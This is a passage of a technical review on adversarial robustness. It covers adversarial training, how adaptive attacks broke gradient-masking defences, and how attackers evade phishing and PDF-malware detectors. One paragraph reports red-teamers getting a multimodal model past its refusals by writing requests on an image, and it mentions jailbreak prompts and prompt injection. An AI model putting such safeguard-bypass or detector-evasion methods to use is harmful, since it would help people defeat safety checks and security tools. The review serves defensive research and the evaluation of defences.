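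Zero is already the best weight in that example, so no direction could have helped. With a second weight, the defender can also miss an available improvement. Suppose the loss is θ₁ + 2θ₂δ, which makes the worst-case loss θ₁ + 2|θ₂|, and both weights start at zero. The gradient at δ = 1 is (1, 2). A step of 0.1 times the gradient, taken against it, moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.2) and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.3. The gradient at δ = −1, another maximiser, is (1, −2). The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step of the same size against it lowers the worst-case loss from 0 to −0.1.

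Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause the same problem unless the steps are tiny. If θ₂ starts at 0.05, δ = 1 is the only maximiser, but the same step raises the worst-case loss from 0.1 to 0.2.

Latorre and colleagues' correction, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), computes many maximisers and uses them together to find a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training, and training was more stable. The networks used smooth units instead of ReLUs and had no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over the batch. With ReLUs and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why. Cevher comments that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

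The convex case suggests one possible reason. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the weights. In that version, the gradient at any one maximiser is a subgradient of the worst-case loss F. A small step against a subgradient can raise F, but it brings the weights closer to any weights with a lower F, so later steps can reverse the increase. Neural network losses are not convex in the weights, so this argument does not guarantee the same result for them.

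*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) later tested DDi on film-review classifiers and found no real benefit. Under one attack, the DDi classifier had 56.5% accuracy and an ordinary one had 17.8%, but the DDi classifier's extreme confidence had disrupted the attack's search. When the attacker rescaled the logits during the search and then tried the resulting texts on the unscaled DDi classifier, its accuracy fell to 18.4%. PGD training with normalised weight gradients created a similar illusion of robustness, with accuracy falling from 58.0% to 17.7%.

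### Training against a weak attacker

PGD makes training slow, so many researchers have tried training with FGSM, which needs only two gradient computations per update, one for the attack and one for the weights. This can work at small budgets, because the loss is often close to linear and FGSM produces examples close to PGD's. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, networks trained this way overfitted to the FGSM examples and had no robustness to PGD.

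Label leaking occurs because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change and produces a very restricted set of examples, so a network can learn to recognise the altered images without becoming robust. Catastrophic overfitting is the current term for a sudden loss of robustness to PGD during FGSM training.

A loss with a hump shows how a network can satisfy FGSM and still fail. Suppose the attacker can choose δ between 0 and 1, and the network has learned the loss

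$$L(\delta) = 0.1 + 4\delta(1-\delta)$$

At δ = 0 the slope is 4, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1, where the loss is only 0.1. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches δ = 0.5, where the loss is 1.1, high enough to guarantee an error if there are two classes. Training on FGSM examples doesn't push the network to flatten the hump between δ = 0 and δ = 1, because none of the training examples fall there.

In Cevher's lecture, the accuracy of an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network under 10-step PGD peaked at 42.64% and fell to 1.49% by the end of training. The final network classified 94.22% of FGSM examples correctly but only 75.43% of unaltered images, a clear sign of label leaking.

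You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, review many remedies. Some start FGSM from a random point or from the perturbation saved in the previous pass through the data. Others penalise the network if its gradient changes direction between nearby points. You and Lee keep the cheap attack and change the loss that the defender minimises. If z is the list of logits for the original image and z′ the list for the altered one, then

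$$L(z') \;\le\; L(z) + (z'-z)\cdot\nabla L(z) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|z'-z\|_2^2$$

The bound holds because cross-entropy is convex in the logits and its curvature is at most ½. You and Lee train on the right-hand side, whose last term penalises any large change in the logits, including one that favours the correct class. Suppose a two-class network gives an image a logit of 2 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and FGSM raises the first to 5. The loss in ordinary adversarial training is then 0.007, which leaves little to correct. The new loss is 2.02, so training strongly pushes the network to respond less to the attack.

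Training starts with the bound alone and gradually shifts the weight back to the ordinary loss, because the bound becomes too pessimistic as the network improves. The paper reports clear gains in robustness for several existing methods with little extra training time. But the bound covers only the perturbation that the attack found, so the loss under a better attack could exceed it.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AT-Field*, compared ten fast training methods on CIFAR-10, including their own. None collapsed, and none lost more than 0.6 points under AutoAttack between its best checkpoint and its last. Some of the final results were:

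| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under 50-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 83.69% | 45.96% | 42.80% |
| FGSM with stronger noise (N-FGSM) | 80.35% | 48.51% | 44.54% |
| FGSM from saved perturbations (FGSM-PGI) | 81.71% | 54.38% | 48.60% |
| FGSM with smoothing and weight averaging (FGSM-LAW) | 82.19% | 55.94% | 48.12% |

Testing with PGD overstates how well the newer methods work. FGSM-LAW beats a simple random start by 10 points under PGD but by only 5.3 points under AutoAttack.

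### Training against PGD also overfits

A stronger attack prevents the sudden collapse, but robustness can still decline slowly. This happens in robust overfitting, where accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images while it falls on new ones. In Cevher's results, the test accuracy of a PGD-trained network under 10-step PGD fell from 46.74% at its best to 39.90% at the end of training. Two popular variants of adversarial training also declined, TRADES from 47.85% to 42.31% and MART from 49.08% to 41.12%.

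The measured decline depends on the attack. Under Auto-PGD, the same PGD-trained network lost less than two points of accuracy. But the final network was more accurate under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD, so Auto-PGD was the weaker attack on that network and its result understates the decline.

Robey and colleagues attribute the decline to the zero-sum formula. Training against BETA, their margin attack, nearly removed the decline. With 20 steps instead of 10, BETA training also raised peak accuracy under Auto-PGD to 45.27%, 0.9 points above 10-step PGD training. But 20-step BETA takes 180 gradient steps per image, 20 for each wrong class, compared with 10 for PGD, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin.

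*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes the decline to a change in the game during training. Late in the run, defenders usually cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The paper argues that the model then memorises non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the training labels but that an attacker can reverse within the budget.

The budget ε probably matters as well. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) derives an upper bound on the gap between robust loss on training data and on new data. The bound grows with ε, which is consistent with the finding that robust overfitting gets worse at larger budgets. But an upper bound can't show what causes the gap, and this one assumes that the worst-case loss is convex in the weights.

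### Exact best responses that never settle

Non-robust features can cause problems even when the model and the attacker both compute perfect best responses to unlimited data. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a two-class linear classifier. Each feature has an average of μ for one class and −μ for the other. A feature is non-robust if the attacker's ℓ∞ budget is at least |μ|, because the attacker can then move each class's average to zero or past it.

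Suppose a feature averages 0.01 for "plus" examples and −0.01 for "minus" examples, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.02. The defender starts with a positive weight on the feature. In each round, the attacker makes the most harmful change, and the defender then retrains fully on the changed examples.

| Round | Weight before the attack | Attacker's shift to "plus" examples | New "plus" average | Weight after retraining |
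|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | +0.02 | 0.03 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |

The attacker shifts the "minus" examples by the same amount in the opposite direction. After the first attack, low values of the feature indicate "plus", so the defender's best response is a negative weight. The attacker then reverses the shift, which makes a positive weight best again. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights.

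Yet the game has an equilibrium in fixed strategies, and every equilibrium gives the same classifier. In the example, the attacker shifts each class by only 0.01, half the budget, which makes both averages zero. The feature then no longer helps predict the label, so the defender gives it zero weight. At zero weight, shifting the feature has no effect on the classifier's output, so the attacker has no reason to change.

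That tie is also why alternating best responses can miss the equilibrium. A full shift of 0.02 is another best response to zero weight, but it would lead the defender to choose a negative weight and restart the cycle. Latorre and colleagues' problem is closely related because the defender there also goes wrong by responding to only one of several equally good attacks.

Balcan and colleagues avoid the cycle by writing the attacker's reply into the defender's loss. For a linear classifier the worst change has an exact formula, so the loss on an example becomes

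$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - y\,(w\cdot x) + \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

Now the defender accounts for the attacker's reaction to every change in the weights. In the example, each unit of weight on the feature adds 0.01 to the average margin, but the attack subtracts 0.02, so the best weight is zero.

One experiment compared alternating best responses with a combined loss on artificial data. The data had one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating best responses produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the combined loss gave 70% for both. In a second experiment, the classifier had to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with a budget of 64/255. Alternating training had reached about 20% robust accuracy after ten rounds and the combined loss about 80%.

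In those digit experiments the defender took five gradient steps after each attack. When it took only one, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. Alternating training did worse as more steps brought the defender closer to a full best response, trailing by about 10 points with two steps and almost 20 with three. Mądry and colleagues' loop takes one step per attack, so the cycle is probably less of a danger in ordinary adversarial training than one might expect from the theorem.

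Mianjy and Arora proved in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* that adversarial training of two-layer networks converges if a linear boundary can separate the classes. Their attacker maximises a lower bound on the classification error rather than cross-entropy, which gives an upper bound.

For deep networks, Xu and colleagues look for cycles between training images instead of between attacker and defender. They treat each image as a player whose objective is to lower the loss on its own batch. Suppose one batch contains a cat that an attack has made resemble a dog, and another contains a real dog. The network represents the two images similarly but must label them differently, so an update for one batch can undo an update for the other. Adversarial training creates many such pairs. The argument relies on a linear approximation within each update and does not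 show that these conflicts would keep training from settling if the updates were small enough.

The proposed remedy, AT-Field, adds the most similar clean image to the loss for each adversarial example. It raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.33% to 48.58% over TDAT, the method it builds on, but training took 20% to 50% more computation. Choosing the clean images at random removed the benefit, so similarity seems to matter. By the last checkpoint, however, AT-Field's lead had shrunk to 0.03 points. TDAT's accuracy had not declined at all, so the results only weakly support the idea that cycles were holding it back.

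## Do real attackers behave like a gradient attack?

Adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who can read the weights, spends nothing on each attempt, gains equally from any wrong label and never moves an input further than ε. Few people who fool classifiers for profit fit that description. Most have to spend time on their attacks, want a specific outcome and can change the input as much as they like, as long as it still serves their purpose.

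Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

- **Indistinguishable change:** the attacker receives an input and must alter it so slightly that nobody can tell.
- **Content-preserving change:** the attacker receives an input and may alter it visibly, as the boxing pirates do, but the content must survive.
- **Non-suspicious input:** anything that looks real will do, such as a disguise at a guarded entrance.
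- **Content-constrained input:** anything will do if it carries the payload, such as an advertisement or working malware.
- **Unconstrained input:** anything at all will do, as for a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Attacks with a small ε come closest to the first kind. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would have to attack this way and found no compelling example. They also point out that a small norm is a poor test of what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in every ℓp norm.

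Gilmer and colleagues argue that the attacker often mentioned in papers on defences, who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars miss it, could knock the sign over instead. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid traffic-camera fines gains little from a number plate that fools only the software, because a person may review the photograph. A spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs would defeat both the software and the reviewer.

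Some attackers don't need to modify their inputs. In the "test set attack", they submit ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake. This takes about 8 images on average against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which has 87.3% clean accuracy, and about 21 against the normally trained version, which has 95.2%.

### What the incident records show

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these samples were unlike anything in the training data.

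They also examined 100 phishing pages that had evaded the detector. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos.

Neither search was likely to find a skilful gradient attack. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that the database depends on reports from journalists, users and researchers. It would therefore miss any evasion that nobody noticed. The 9,000 samples were all close to the decision boundary, so they would not include a page that the detector confidently judged harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. Their evidence shows that simple tricks work and that attackers use them, but it cannot show how rare gradient attacks are.

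Later work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, part of a Microsoft team that attacks the company's AI products to find weaknesses, supports the same conclusion. They report that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused to help with illegal activities when they typed the request, but often complied when they wrote the instructions on an image. They also note that handwritten prompts for bypassing safeguards circulate online much more widely than the suffixes that GCG produces. But these testers only imitate attackers, so their results are still better evidence of which attacks work than of what criminals do.

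*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* collected 140 mentions of AI-specific vulnerabilities from companies' policies on reporting security flaws. Only 5 concerned adversarial examples, and 14 concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model processes. This count reflects the companies' priorities, not attackers' behaviour. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still relied on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. Better records would help, but *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that reporting of AI security incidents still lacked practical standards.

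### When does an attack pay?

A real attacker, Apruzzese and colleagues argue, chooses the cheapest way to reach the goal. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, express this as a game in which the attacker earns R₊ for each success, loses R₋ for each failure and pays O for each attempt. If a is the attack's success rate, then

$$\text{expected payoff per attempt} = a\,R_+ - (1-a)\,R_- - O$$

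This is zero when the success rate equals

$$\mu = \frac{O + R_-}{R_+ + R_-}$$

Suppose a success earns £5, a failure costs £3 and each attempt costs £1. The threshold μ is then (1 + 3)/(5 + 3), or 50%.

| Success rate | Expected payoff per attempt | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −£0.80 | Never attack |
| 50% | £0 | Indifferent |
| 60% | £0.80 | Always attack |

An attacker whose success rate is exactly μ is indifferent and may attack any share of the time, but Samsinger and colleagues doubt that this case matters much in practice. They expect most attackers to be in the last row, because failed attacks usually go unpunished and computing is cheap. With no penalty and a cost of one penny per attempt, the threshold in the example falls to 0.2%. A defence that halved the success rate would then reduce the attacker's income without stopping the attacks.

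That conclusion depends on an assumption about start-up costs, such as the time spent studying the target and building a tool. Samsinger and colleagues assume that the attacker pays these costs even without attacking, so they do not affect the choice. But someone deciding whether to begin would count them. If the tool takes £4,000 worth of work and each attempt earns £0.80, the attacker needs 5,000 attempts to break even. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not optimising an adversarial example.

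A less successful attack can also be the best response because it costs less. Suppose each success earns £5 and failures carry no penalty. A gradient attack on a phishing detector works 90% of the time but takes £3 of effort per page, while cropping the logo works 60% of the time and takes £0.10. After costs, the gradient attack earns an average of £1.50 per page and cropping earns £2.90. A researcher who ranked the two by the detector's error rate would put the gradient attack first, even though it earns the attacker less.

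Researchers seldom measure these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. Attack papers usually count queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

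Gradient ascent can still be useful when the attacker's payoff is not the model's loss. In *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019) give the attacker a separate payoff function and run gradient ascent on it. They prove that the search converges to the attacker's best response under conditions that include the payoff having a single maximum. However, the defender has to know the attacker's payoff, and few companies could write that down.

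### The altered file still has to work

A malware detector first turns each file into a list of features, such as its size and whether it contains a certain object. *Raze to the Ground* (2023), a study of attacks on phishing detectors, distinguishes feature-space attacks, which change only the list of features, from problem-space attacks, which change the web page itself. A gradient shows how to change the features, but the attacker needs a real file with the altered features. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) therefore considers gradient attacks on such detectors usable only if the attacker can make the changes in practice.

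The size of a feature change is a poor guide to whether an attacker can make it. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that malware authors can add any number of instructions that do nothing, which may change the features a great deal without breaking the malware. Removing one JavaScript tag is a tiny change, but it can disable the malware. Some combinations of feature changes are impossible, such as adding an object to a PDF while making the file smaller and changing nothing else.

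Tong and colleagues tested whether training four detectors of malicious PDFs against feature-space attacks protects them from attacks on real files. SL2013 and Hidost look for particular paths in a file's internal structure, using 6,087 and 961 yes-or-no features respectively. The other two are versions of PDFRate that use 135 features of the file's content and metadata, one as numbers and the other as yes-or-no values.

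The real attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF. It produces 48 variants per generation for up to 20 generations, keeping those that look most promising. It runs each variant in an isolated environment to check that the file is still malicious, and it sees only the detector's score. The feature-space attack instead searched for a feature list x′ that minimised

$$f(x') + \lambda\,\|x' - x\|_2^2$$

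where f is the detector's "malicious" score, x is the original list and λ sets the price of changing it. Because most of the features were yes-or-no values, the search altered one feature at a time instead of following a gradient. The experiment therefore tests the assumption that an attacker makes small changes in feature space, which many gradient attacks share, but not gradients themselves.

Tong and colleagues retrained each detector repeatedly on the examples an attack produced, then ran EvadeML on 100 new malicious files. The table shows the share of files that EvadeML failed to disguise.

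| Detector | Original | Trained on feature-space attack | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Feature-space training helped the two structure-based detectors but left them much weaker than training on EvadeML did, probably because it included impossible examples, in which "malware" had lost the parts that made it harmful. Tong and colleagues identified features that an attacker cannot change alone without breaking the malware, and found only eight among SL2013's 6,087. One was typically the path to a script that runs when the file opens. When they repeated the feature-space training with these features fixed, SL2013 withstood EvadeML on 87% of files, and Hidost withstood it on 100%.

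Training on EvadeML did not protect the detectors from other attacks. MalGAN, which trains a neural network to choose features to add, evaded most EvadeML-trained detectors on every file. It evaded none of the detectors trained in feature space with the essential features fixed. MalGAN produced only a list of features, although Tong and colleagues say an attacker could easily add the corresponding objects to a PDF. Another attack rewrote telltale keywords in hexadecimal code. The numerical version of PDFRate caught only 30% of the resulting files after training on EvadeML, but all of them after feature-space training.

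Realism therefore mattered less than it first appeared to. Training on one real attack taught the detectors to resist that attack, but training on the abstract version protected them against a wider range of attacks once it left out impossible changes. The study covers only PDFs and one family of classifier, so other kinds of malware could give different results.

### Attacking without the weights

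Outsiders usually cannot compute a deployed model's gradients, but they may have other ways to attack it. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, distinguish attackers who have data similar to the training data, those who can submit inputs and see the scores, and those who see only the final decision. The first can train a substitute model and hope that adversarial examples made for it also fool the deployed one. The other two can search for adversarial examples by querying the deployed model.

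When an attacker has limited knowledge, the best response is the change with the highest *expected* payoff. Suppose the attacker thinks the target is equally likely to be any of five models. One change fools only the first model, with great confidence, and another narrowly fools the other four. The second change has an 80% chance of success, so it is the best response even if the target turns out to be the first model.

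Not having the weights weakens some attacks much more than others. Transferred attacks worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge against Biggio and colleagues' PDF detectors, but they mostly failed between Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifiers. In Tong and colleagues' tests, EvadeML used only the detectors' scores and still evaded the original SL2013 on 84 of 100 files, and Hidost and the numerical PDFRate on 98 each. A perfect white-box attack could have evaded SL2013 on at most 16 more files, and each of the other two on at most 2 more.

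An attacker's freedom to change the input can matter more than knowledge of the model. Even the longest PGD attack fooled Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network on fewer than a tenth of the digits, because it had to stay within ε. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across each digit, leaving it readable. They needed a median of 6 queries to find an error, without access to the weights.

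Queries can cost money too. At a penny each, the 5,000 that Square may use would cost £50, far more than a £5 reward. Some systems also make querying difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, whose first layers are designed to block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful, and the detector does not respond immediately, so a spammer may never learn which change worked.

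### Why plan for the worst case anyway?

A designer cannot tell from records of past attacks what future attackers will do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence has to withstand attacks not yet developed as well as existing ones. The cost of an attack can also fall quickly, because once someone publishes a working tool, other attackers no longer have to pay to build one.

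Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the others' argument that a model that makes mistakes on more of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. He argued that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. FGSM can reach only a tiny part of the input space, yet it finds an error on most undefended models. He suggested weighing clean accuracy against robustness by estimating deployment conditions, since assuming attackers are always present is usually as unrealistic as assuming they never are.

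Samsinger and colleagues turn that advice into a formula. If a defence lowers clean accuracy by A points and raises accuracy under attack by B points, it is worth using when attacks make up more than A/(A + B) of inputs. With a loss of 8 points and a gain of 40, the threshold is 8/48, or about 17%. They report roughly the same threshold for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and about 10% for the best of another set of defences. The formula assumes every mistake is equally harmful. If missing an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the threshold in the example drops to about 2%.

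A worst-case guarantee covers attackers with any goal, but only if they make changes the designer allowed for. Drawing a line across a digit, for example, exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The designer therefore doesn't need to know future attackers' payoffs, but still has to predict what they will be able to change.

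## Can a defence work by making gradients useless?

PGD needs a gradient that points towards a mistake, and a defender can remove it without retraining the model. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier. Most photographs stay easy to recognise, so clean accuracy may hardly change. But a tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient with respect to the original image is zero and PGD never moves. The model then looks almost perfectly robust, and the defence takes far less work than adversarial training.

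A defence that makes gradients useless doesn't remove the adversarial examples, so an attacker only needs another way to find them. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. They describe three kinds and a way to test each.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

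Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains a non-differentiable step, such as rounding, or because its arithmetic is unstable. An evaluator can test such a defence with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass but replaces the problematic step with a similar smooth function on the backward pass.

For example, suppose the correct class leads by 2.75 − 5r, where r is a pixel's rounded value. A pixel at 0.52 rounds to 0.5, so the lead is 0.25 and the true gradient is zero. Rounding changes the pixel very little, so the evaluator treats r as equal to the pixel when computing the gradient and gets −5. This suggests that raising the pixel will reduce the lead. With a budget of 0.1, the evaluator can raise the pixel to 0.62, which rounds to 0.6 and changes the lead to −0.25.

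Thermometer encoding, a real defence of this kind, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of about 8/255, or 80% with adversarial training added. Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30% by replacing each jump in the encoding with a ramp on the backward pass. The 30% is well below the 47% they measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has no encoding. The combined defence had been trained against a weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist this one.

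Stochastic gradients occur when a defence makes random choices at test time, so that each gradient reflects only one draw of those choices. The attacker can average the gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose a pixel's true gradient is 0.1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient has the right sign only 54% of the time, but an average over 100 draws has the right sign 84% of the time.

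One such defence randomly switched off units inside the network. Its inventors had tested it with only a single gradient step, and an attack that averaged ten gradients at every step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its inventors had called an attack over many more random patterns computationally "impossible", but averaging reduced this defence's accuracy to 0% too, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that averaging works less well against a defender who picks at random between whole networks.

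Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive stages, so 100 stages with a slope of 0.5 shrink the gradient by a factor of about 10³⁰, and 100 stages with a slope of 1.5 enlarge it by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. Some defences create such a chain by "purifying" each image, or repeatedly adjusting it until it looks more like the training data. Because the purified image is close to the original, an evaluator can use BPDA to skip the chain on the backward pass. The evaluator can also use a smooth function to generate images that the purifier would leave alone, and search only among those.

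### How nine defences fared

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that reported robustness to white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Within the limits each paper had set for the attacker, the new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. For four of them, the reported and corrected figures were:

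| Defence | Main gradient problem | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest one that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged and so offer no protection. The real version searches imprecisely, and its remaining robustness came from the resulting errors. They interfered with the first attack, and a second attack using BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time.

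The two papers whose results held up both used adversarial training.

### From 50% to 0.16%

By 2020, nearly every paper on a new defence included an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether these attacks were good enough. They got past all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, using only well-known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an older defence without adapting it to the new one.

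One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs (a tenth of them in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the class scores can change abruptly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its inventors reported 13.1% accuracy under attack with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

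Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the scores along a random direction and saw flat stretches separated by jumps, even though no pixel had changed by more than 0.1% of its range. A gradient measures only the slope of the current flat stretch, so it misses the jumps, which account for most of the change in the scores.

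They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random changes at every step. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The defence had removed the benefit of adversarial training, probably because the jumps also disrupted the attack used in training.

The inventors had tested their defence with attacks transferred from another network. But according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they are unlikely to disprove a reported accuracy of 50%.

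Another of the thirteen defences masked its gradients by accident. Its code took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm, which mathematically leaves the score unchanged but makes the computed gradient unstable. Removing the two operations was enough to break the defence.

In a third case, the attack's objective was the main problem. The defence added random noise to each input and rejected the input if its scores changed in an unusual way. Its inventors reported detecting 71.4% of attacks, and they had already tested it against PGD with averaging over the noise. But PGD makes a model abnormally confident in the wrong class, which this detector also picks up. Tramèr and colleagues instead made each altered image imitate the scores of an ordinary image from another class, again averaging over the noise. Their attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of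 the altered images.

### Robustness that disappears when the scores are rescaled

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues made a film-review classifier extremely confident by multiplying its logits by a large constant. This changed none of its answers, so clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, but average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.98%. Accuracy under PWWS, an attack that replaces words, rose from 20.42% to 59.29%.

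PWWS chooses replacements by how much they lower the model's confidence, so it gets very little information when confidence is always close to 100%. But any text that fools the original classifier also fools the overconfident one, so Raina and colleagues rescaled the logits during the search, as they did when they tested DDi. Using the scale that best fitted a set of labelled reviews eliminated the apparent gain, with accuracy under PWWS falling to 20.45%.

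Making the classifier extremely *unsure* also raised its accuracy under PWWS slightly, to 25.17%. Fitting the scale to labelled reviews did not remove that gain, but searching directly for the scale that made attacks strongest lowered accuracy to 20.86%.

Raina and colleagues recommend rescaling in every robustness test, and their own defence shows why. They divided the logits by 200 during training, which pushes the model to separate the classes more widely. Even with rescaling, accuracy under PWWS rose from 21.36% to 31.49%, so extreme confidence did not cause this gain.

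Image classifiers have the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives some images more weight than others, and found gradient masking that was hard to detect unless the attacker rescaled the logits. Masking can also happen unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks trained to read marks on ballots, traced them to rounding in very confident models, and avoided them with a modified DLR loss.

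### Warning signs

Masked gradients often leave traces in a paper's own results. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack that uses no gradients succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker has an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
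- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

With an unlimited budget, for instance, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy above zero means the search failed, unless the model gives every image the same label. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its inventors' own tests, where transferred examples lowered accuracy to 67% and the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. One of the ballot networks showed the fifth sign, because Auto-PGD did not steadily improve as the budget grew.

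These signs show that an attack is working badly, but not why. Their absence proves little, since the noise-based detector showed no clear warning signs before Tramèr and colleagues defeated it. Overconfidence can also hide the second sign. PWWS, which uses probabilities instead of gradients, also failed.

Careful testing can also support a defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that purify images by compressing and reconstructing them. The Hyperprior model did well against attacks that used its true gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. Two models that produce more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy under the same tests. Against one of these, attacks using the true gradients were the strongest or nearly the strongest, as expected when gradients are not masked. But at a budget of 16/255, an approximate gradient sometimes worked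 better, so some masking may remain at large budgets.

Privacy researchers have recently made the same mistake with defences against model inversion attacks, which use gradients to reconstruct a model's training data. Some of these defences work by changing the gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers kept testing such defences with fixed attacks, and that simple adaptations of those attacks recovered substantially more private information.

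### Can AI agents test defences?

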